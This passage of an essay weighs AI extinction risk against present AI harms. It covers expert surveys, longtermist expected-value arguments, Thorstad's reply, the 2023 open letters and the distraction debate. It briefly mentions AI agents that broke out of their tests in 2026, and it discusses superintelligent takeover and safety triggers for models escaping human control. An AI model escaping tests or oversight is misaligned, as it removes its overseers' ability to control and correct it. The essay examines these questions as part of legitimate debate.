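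Müller and Cannon think this way out needs much more defence. Kant, for one, held that more rational beings understand morality better and are more strongly motivated to act on it. Bostrom answers that his thesis could hold even if Kant is right, because someone might build an agent that plans superbly but lacks whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether knowing what is right is enough to motivate anyone to do it, and it would be unwise to rely on either answer when building a superintelligence.

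Reflection would not guarantee safety. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and they think a superintelligent being might accept them. They do not advocate this view, and they add that such an extinction might not harm anyone. But people could hardly rely on a machine that might reach this conclusion. They also concede that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly.

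A simpler objection is that Bostrom's thesis does not show that hostile AI is likely. He says in a footnote that he is claiming only that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, but complains that writers treat this theoretical possibility as if it made hostile AI probable. Estimating how likely a bad combination is requires evidence about how companies train AI systems and what those systems then do.

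Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply this step, and reviewers have criticized their attempt. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, objected that they do not distinguish imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. An AI system could have somewhat different values from its makers and still have no inclination to kill anyone, just as most people differ in their values without wanting to kill each other. Defenders of the book can answer that small differences matter little among people who are about equally powerful and need one another, but could matter a great deal if one side became far stronger and no longer needed the other.

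Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its case depended on a sudden jump in AI ability, an assumption it did too little to defend. If AI improves gradually, developers can watch weaker systems fail and learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people can learn only so much from systems they are able to stop, because the first failure of a system they cannot stop may leave them no chance to try again. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 gave developers the kind of warning Collier had in mind, but developers may not learn enough from it. These objections are a good reason to reject the near-certainty in the book's title, but the moral argument requires a much lower probability of extinction.

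### How likely experts think extinction is

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

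A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean hardly changed, which suggests that concern grew mostly among researchers who had previously given low figures. AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

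The researchers' answers varied widely. A quarter gave 1% or less, as Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, and he concludes that outsiders cannot defer to a consensus because there is none. The sample also has problems. About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to do so. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. The answers also predate the AI models of 2025 and 2026.

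Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous survey for framing its questions in a way that promoted the idea of an existential threat. The survey's organiser replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Asking people for the probability of an unprecedented event may well make them take it more seriously, but this can hardly explain why the median rose between two surveys that asked the same question.

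People often misquote the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so the median for extinction alone may be lower.

Individual researchers have given much higher figures, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several with their conditions. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He was giving a personal view, and later said the risk from current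 models remains low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts questioned by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

| Who | Estimate | Event and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times Australia |
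| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, at no stated time | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | 60–80% | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | Omni |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

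Others in the Nordic survey thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a figure. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because people will get their information through AI.

Most researchers in the AI Impacts survey were also more concerned about harms closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can consistently put the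 chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about a likelier harm. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much worse extinction would be than the likelier harm.

### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

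Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. If we count only deaths, they are right. With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill only about 80 million more. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild. Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Extinction would therefore prevent nearly all the happiness people might ever have. It would also end science, art and moral progress, so people who are not utilitarians can also find Parfit's conclusion attractive.

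Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, develops this idea. Bostrom attached numbers to it in his 2013 paper on existential risk. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8. Lowering the risk of extinction by that amount saves, in expectation:

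10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

An action whose effect is too small for anyone to notice would thus be worth a hundred million lives. This is his cautious figure, and he also gives much larger totals that include people in space and digital minds. The number of families in the Dutch scandal looks negligible next to even the cautious figure, which is why the argument troubles people in AI ethics.

The calculation counts a life that might never begin as equal to the life of someone who already exists. Many philosophers reject this because someone who never exists does not miss anything. Longtermists reply that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be only agony, which suggests that the welfare of possible people does count. Some of their opponents accept a duty to avoid creating miserable lives but deny any duty to create happy ones, so in their view Bostrom's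 10^16 lives add nothing to the case against extinction.

### Thorstad's reply

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that future lives count but challenges Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies a small change in risk by humanity's entire possible future. Humanity could survive this century and still die out in a later one. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad therefore calculates what the future is worth if the risk of extinction continues.

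Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that each carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. The gain over the original value is fv, which does not depend on r.

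| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1v | 1.5v | 0.5v |
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 99v | 99.5v | 0.5v |

Even eliminating this century's risk would add only v, the value of one century. Halving a higher risk reduces the probability of extinction by more, but the future being saved is also shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. This is awkward for longtermists who argue from the enormous value of the future and also insist that humanity is in great danger.

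In Bostrom's example, a century contains a billion lives. If every century carries a 10% risk, lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 removes one ten-millionth of it. By Thorstad's formula, that saves 100 lives in expectation, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. The formula gives Bostrom's figure only if the risk in later centuries is about one in ten million per century.

Thorstad also considers that later centuries could be better or more populous than this one. If the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, the gain rises from fv to fv/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the gain is five times as large, which is still far from astronomical.

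Longtermists can still assign a very large value to reducing extinction risk if the risk is high now and falls steeply later. Philosophers call this period of high risk a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every century after it. The future is then worth about 8,000v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds about 200v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% forever. For the value to be this large, the perils must also end soon. If they last for 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving them, and the same cut is worth about 3v.

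The risk of extinction might fall if humanity settled other planets, so that no single disaster would reach everyone, or if political institutions learned to control dangerous technology. Neither is a strong reason to expect the risk from AI to fall. A hostile superintelligence could follow people to other planets, and self-sustaining settlements there are probably a long way off. Technology has so far given people new ways to destroy themselves faster than governments have learned to control them.

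Many longtermists hope that a superintelligence that shares human values could protect people from pandemics, wars and rival machines for as long as civilisation lasts. This would produce the steep fall in extinction risk that the argument requires, and it would explain why the present century matters so much. It also requires two bold claims, that AI may soon be able to kill everyone and that, if it doesn't, it will keep everyone safe almost indefinitely. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has reason to doubt both claims.

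A longtermist does not have to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 1% chance of the steep fall described above, and the risk otherwise stays at 20%, the same cut has an expected value of about 2v, roughly twenty times its value under constant risk. This is a good reply to the claim that Thorstad has shown that reducing extinction risk is unimportant. But the result depends on a guess about safety over thousands of centuries, and there is very little evidence on whether 1% is too high or too low.

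### The argument without future people

The argument is strong even without counting future generations. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. Extinction would kill the Dutch parents who want compensation from their government and the workers who label training data, so this argument does not set the interests of people in the far future against those of people now.

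An argument that counts only people alive today depends much less on philosophy, because it requires no view about unborn people or about the risk in the year 3000. It depends instead on whether anyone can reduce the risk, and at what cost. If a programme costing €1 billion lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at €12,500 each. Most rich countries pay more than that to prevent a death. If the programme made no difference, the money would be wasted. Surveys of extinction probabilities cannot show whether a programme would work, because a risk can be large without anyone knowing how to reduce it.

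This version makes extinction less special. A pandemic that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, and preventing a certain disaster with 100 million deaths would matter slightly more than removing one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk would save 80 existing people in expectation. That is well worth doing if it is cheap, but would not outweigh every other claim on public money.

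### Very small probabilities

Calculations with huge stakes and tiny probabilities lead to a problem that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minute chance of receiving it has a higher expected value than keeping the wallet. If Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, he has to give up the wallet.

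Critics say Bostrom's argument about a hundred million lives works in the same way, because a large enough future can justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. The most common reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of 10%, and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

However, that reply confuses two probabilities. The chance of a catastrophe may be 10%, while the chance that one donation or one career prevents it is perhaps one in a billion. A defender can compare this to voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but voting can still make sense because voters together decide the result, which affects everyone. The comparison works for a large joint effort with a reasonable chance of success, such as an international agreement on AI, but is less helpful for an isolated project whose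 only justification is the number of people who might live in the future.

It is hard to know even whether an action with a very small effect raises or lowers the risk. Someone might found a safety-minded AI company to reduce the risk but in fact speed up a race between companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times Australia. If an action is about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, multiplying its effect by 10^16 lives increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

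Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. This blocks the mugger's argument, but the threshold is arbitrary, and people could evade it by dividing a serious risk into many small ones. Others put an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Adding more people to an already enormous future then makes hardly any difference to its value, which weakens Bostrom's argument as well as the mugger's. Neither proposal affects someone who has good evidence that a particular policy would lower the risk by a whole percentage point.

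### Duties to people already wronged

Expected-value reasoning compares good outcomes without regard to who brings them about or what that person or institution did before. But most people think that someone who has harmed another person has a particular obligation to that person. The Dutch state took money from parents on false grounds, so it has to repay them. It could not keep the money because spending it on AI safety research would save more lives per euro. Likewise, an AI company whose product discriminates has to stop the discrimination, however much good the company does elsewhere.

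Many longtermists accept this. They can say that people should first respect others' rights and repair the wrongs they have done, then spend their remaining money and time where it does the most good. A philanthropist who has wronged nobody may then choose AI safety over a campaign against biased software. Extinction would also violate the rights of everyone alive, particularly if a few companies took the risk without asking anyone.

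This reply works better for private donors than for governments and AI companies. Governments and companies have present victims to compensate and some influence over extinction risk, so they cannot leave either task to others. Duties of repair require them to compensate victims even where this saves no lives. But those duties do not settle how much a government should spend on preventing future discrimination compared with preventing extinction, because both protect people from harm that has not happened yet. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims is a separate, empirical question.

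### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, criticise the movement behind the argument. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group together seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of all seven hope that technology will transform humanity or let it spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from 20th-century eugenics, which sought to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children. They also argue that the same ideas now drive the race to build AGI, both among people who promise it will bring utopia and among people who warn of extinction.

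Gebru and Torres see a continuity between eugenicists' confidence about which people were valuable and longtermists' confidence about which futures are, and they have some historical evidence for it. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant long before it had any significant effect.

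The obvious reply is that an argument can be sound whatever its origins. Julian Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. The bundle also includes both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent it. Many of the hundreds of researchers who gave AI Impacts a probability of 10% or more probably have no connection to any of the seven ideologies.

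An argument's origins matter more when it rests on its authors' judgement. Bostrom defines existential risk partly by humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and somebody has to decide what is desirable. If most of the people deciding share a background and a set of hopes, they may see catastrophe in a future that others would be content with, such as the comfortable plateau that Bostrom counts as permanent stagnation. The critique therefore has some force against the claim that humanity must fulfil a cosmic potential, but hardly any against the argument from 80 million expected deaths, since wanting people to stay alive requires no particular ideology.

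Gebru and Torres also object to AGI on engineering grounds. Engineers test a product against its intended uses, and nobody can do that properly for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the companies to stop pursuing AGI, though they reject almost everything else in Gebru and Torres's critique.

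## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

Before 2023, the people arguing about whether the risk of extinction should take priority over present harms were mostly philosophers, AI researchers and donors. Two open letters in spring 2023 brought the question to newspapers and governments. Many people in AI ethics responded that the warnings were harmful because they diverted attention and money from people AI was already hurting.

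### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that companies followed them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that other AI research could continue and that systems already on the market could stay available.

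The signatories worried about losing control of civilisation, but they also asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda and take over even fulfilling jobs. Their proposals included new regulators, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

Within days, more than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed the letter calling for a pause on AI development, and the count later passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute also listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signatories. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and the institute then began verifying names. The magazine adds that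 the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply they published on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), the research organisation Gebru founded.

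They agreed with some of the proposals and noted that they had recommended watermarks themselves in 2021. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do. People who imagine a mind behind ChatGPT's answers are more likely to trust them, and may blame mistakes on the machine instead of the company that built it. The four also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation, massive data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

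They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

The claim that the pause letter addressed "none" of the present harms is too strong. The signatories asked about propaganda, wrote that unelected technology leaders should not decide such questions, and proposed watermarks and liability. However, they did not mention data workers or stolen data, and their main demand offered little to people already harmed by existing systems, which would have stayed in use.

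Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4", and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In May, after Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote for the Oxford Internet Institute that readers should not mistake science fiction for science. They argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people and the planet. One of their examples was the estimated 360,000 gallons of water (about 1.4 million litres) that a medium-sized data centre uses each day for cooling.

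### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 a second non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter warning. *Statement on AI Risk* states in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories asked for no particular law, pause or budget. The organisers said that experts found it hard to voice their most serious concerns, and that a short text would make this easier and show how many people shared them.

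Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of release. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose idea of accumulative risk connects extinction with everyday harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also says it is crucial to address the harms that people around the world already feel, but the sentence that everyone signed and most newspapers printed does not mention them.

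The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected reactions from researchers. Ryan Calo, a law professor, thought that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening existing trends such as inequality and unreliable information. The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its regulation, called the Statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act.

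### The *Nature* editorial

In late June the journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. First, the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate a debate that should include others.

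*Nature*'s editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks, and action to contain them", as the philosopher Huw Price quotes them. Because *Nature* is influential in science policy, its editorial gave the distraction argument much more weight than posts on social media could.

### The distraction argument in its premises

Critics seldom set out their reasoning in full, and different critics stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

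1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction uses up attention and money that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are certain, while extinction is speculative.
4. AI companies gain from talk of extinction.

The conclusion is that people should talk less about extinction and more about present harms. Premises 1 and 2 make up the distraction hypothesis, an empirical claim about how attention to one subject affects attention to another. Premise 3 also requires a moral judgement about how much weight to give certainty relative to the size of a possible harm. Premise 4 explains why companies might encourage talk of extinction, but the conclusion could hold without it.

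The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four colleagues make a moderate version of the charge in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). They argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it disproportionate weight, and so neglect biased algorithms, invented "facts" in chatbot answers, the displacement of artists, misinformation and threats to privacy. They think the warnings also draw attention away from other existential risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections, and from AI's potential benefits, such as helping to find new antibiotics. They still want people to take existential risk from AI seriously, alongside these other concerns.

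They usefully compare AI with other existential risks. If nuclear war is at least as likely as AI to destroy humanity, they write, it seems inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons. But doing more about nuclear weapons would also remove the inconsistency, and the Statement's signatories had named nuclear war and pandemics as global priorities.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender base the charge of distraction on the quality of the evidence. In the passage that Jecker and colleagues quote, Hanna and Bender write that AI already enables routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and healthcare, and spreads hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. They conclude that regulators need science that investigates real harms, not "glorified press releases about existential risks". This version of the charge would still apply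 if regulators had unlimited time, because it concerns what they should accept as evidence.

### Whether attention and money are limited

Attention and money are limited at any one moment, but the amount that goes to AI is not fixed. Häggström argues that attention to one of two neighbouring fields may come at the expense of the other, or it may make people care more about the larger subject that includes both, so that both gain. He thinks only evidence can show which of these happens with AI safety and AI ethics.

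Suppose that newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. After an open letter, they publish 300, half on present harms and half on extinction. The share of coverage about present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of articles about them has almost doubled, from 80 to 150. This helps a campaigner who wants more people to know about biased hiring software, but it may hurt one who needs the issue to be first on a minister's agenda.

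*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. But the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so here too ethics papers could have fallen as a share of the total while growing in number.

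The charge of distraction also depends heavily on whether the same people and funders would otherwise have worked on present harms. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the AI safety and AI ethics literatures and finds that their methods are quite different. Only safety researchers work on most techniques of mechanistic interpretability (tracing the computations inside a model), while ethics researchers write much more about labour conditions and the environment.

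A specialist in the inner workings of neural networks would probably not have studied the pay of data workers instead. Some donors are equally unlikely to move their money to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy, for example, prioritizes the largest harms, so its money for AI safety might otherwise have gone to preventing pandemics.

The distraction hypothesis is most plausible for lawmakers, whose time is harder to expand. It is less plausible for the general public, whose reactions researchers have since tested in experiments.

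### Whether speculation is a reason to wait

The evidence for present harms is far better than the evidence for extinction risk. The Dutch regulator could name the indicator that disadvantaged non-citizens and the months in which officials used it. No comparable record exists for extinction, because it has never happened. Extinction risk is "speculative" in the sense that the evidence about it is poor, but the risk could still be large.

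Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He had made this argument in *Nature and the machines* within weeks of the editorial. Emergency doctors already apply the rule when they examine many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts also apply it when they let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

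His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused elastic seals called O-rings to fail in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers six months earlier of a possible catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching in freezing temperatures was too dangerous. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but after NASA officials reacted with disdain, the company's managers overruled their engineers.

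NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks a technology that might kill everyone should meet a much stricter standard, and suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in every 10 million flights. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, is a million times higher. Even if the surveyed researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, the true risk would still be a thousand times the aviation rate.

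The comparison has a weakness, because the aviation figure is a risk per flight and nobody knows what would correspond to one flight in AI development. Price also concedes that Boisjoly had helped design the system whose failure he predicted, while today's researchers warn about machines that nobody has built. He replies that risk managers often have to use rough estimates from experts, since doing nothing is also a choice. He answers the Pascal's mugging objection with the usual reply that the risk from AI is far from tiny.

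Price's rule is a good reason not to drop the subject just because extinction is unlikely, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its budget between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination. Sætra and Danaher also warn that if people exaggerate a risk, the measures against it could be more burdensome than the risk justifies, and people could lose many of AI's benefits. Price's rule sets a low threshold for investigating a danger, but a burdensome measure such as a long moratorium needs more support than an investigation does.

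Critics who call extinction risk a "distraction" also assume part of what they have to prove. A fire alarm isn't a distraction from work if the building is on fire. Häggström therefore thinks that people who want less talk of extinction should first show that the risk is negligible. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, has called the risk a "ghost story", and he accepts that if she were right, there would be a strong case for spending the money elsewhere. In his experience, AI ethicists who dismiss the risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

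Häggström demands too much. A critic could accept a 1% chance of extinction and still argue that nobody knows how to lower it, while regulators know how to inspect a hiring tool. The critic could then support spending less on preventing extinction for now, without claiming that the danger is imaginary.

### Whether a company's motive matters

Companies could gain from talk of extinction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Executives who warn about extinction look responsible, and can steer lawmakers' attention towards future systems and away from the products their companies sell today. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever people who profit from AI lead the debate on its ethics. But Jecker and colleagues overstate the industry's role when they write that it produced most of the 84 documents reviewed by Jobin and colleagues,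 because companies had issued only 19 of them.

Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that warnings about extinction from AI attract investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while people were making these warnings, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and alarmed researchers. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Statement on AI Risk, as well as executives.

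The suspicion that the open letters served companies' interests fits the Statement better than the pause letter. The pause letter asked companies to stop their most valuable work for six months, which makes it an unlikely advertisement for that work, although a firm that had fallen behind could have used the time to catch up. A company head could sign the Statement without changing anything, and the heads of the leading laboratories kept racing to build more powerful systems.

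Even a proven motive would not make the warning false. A drug company has an interest in saying that its medicine works, so doctors ask for trial results, which may show that it does. A speaker's motive matters when listeners cannot check a claim and must rely on the speaker's word. An executive's signature is therefore weaker evidence of danger than Hinton's, because he had left his job at Google to speak freely. Motives matter even more when a company proposes a particular law, because it may have designed the law to keep out competitors.

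The same test applies to everyone in the dispute. Risto Uuk, a critic of the distraction argument, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Researchers who study present harms also compete for grants and posts. These interests are only a reason to read carefully, because readers can check the reasoning on both sides themselves.

### Whittaker's argument about justice

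Whittaker has another argument, which people often confuse with the charge of distraction. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes it at length from an interview in the online magazine *Slate*. Whittaker says AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged implies that harms to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

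Her objection concerns whose suffering counts as an emergency, so it does not depend on attention or money being limited. If every warning about extinction also brought in extra money for research on discrimination, the distraction hypothesis would be false, but it would still be unjust for officials to treat harm to minorities as minor until everyone was in danger. Her argument would also hold if the risk of extinction were real, although she does not believe it is.

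The obvious reply is that people can warn about extinction without asking anyone to wait. Extinction would also kill everyone on Whittaker's list. But some advocates have spoken much as she describes. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

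Others have been more careful than their critics suggest. Hinton ranked bias and discrimination below the threat from smarter machines, but in the same sentence he called for people to confront both problems urgently. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of cutting the last 14 words of that sentence in the paper where they trace longtermism to eugenics. Silva quotes the sentence with the same words missing.

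Silva and Oduro make the argument about justice measurable. Of the 2,182 safety papers in their collection, 8 mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the ethics papers and 11% of the safety papers. This contrast comes partly from their method, because they put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racism would normally have counted as ethics. But their definitions do not explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing.

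They find a similar gap in the rules that AI companies write for themselves. Most of these safety frameworks require a company to act when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, help launch a serious cyberattack, or escape human control. Few contain any such trigger for discrimination, however many people it affects. The chip maker Nvidia is an exception, as its framework refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. Cohere's also covers discriminatory results of ordinary use. These exceptions support part of Whittaker's case, since they show that a company can choose to treat discrimination as a safety problem.

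### Dealing with both

Sætra and Danaher think the quarrel looks strange to professional risk managers, because companies routinely prepare for both likely small losses and unlikely ruin. They imagine a chemical company that faces both spills and a long-term threat to its whole business. If one executive raised the spills and another raised the long-term threat, sensible managers would plan for both.

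They propose that people place each AI risk on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. Their tentative version puts extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. For each risk, a company or government can then choose among four standard responses:

- Tolerate it: acknowledge the risk and do nothing for now.
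- Treat it: make changes that reduce it.
- Transfer it: get someone else, such as an insurer, to bear the loss.
- Terminate it: stop the activity, as the pause letter asked AI companies to do for six months.

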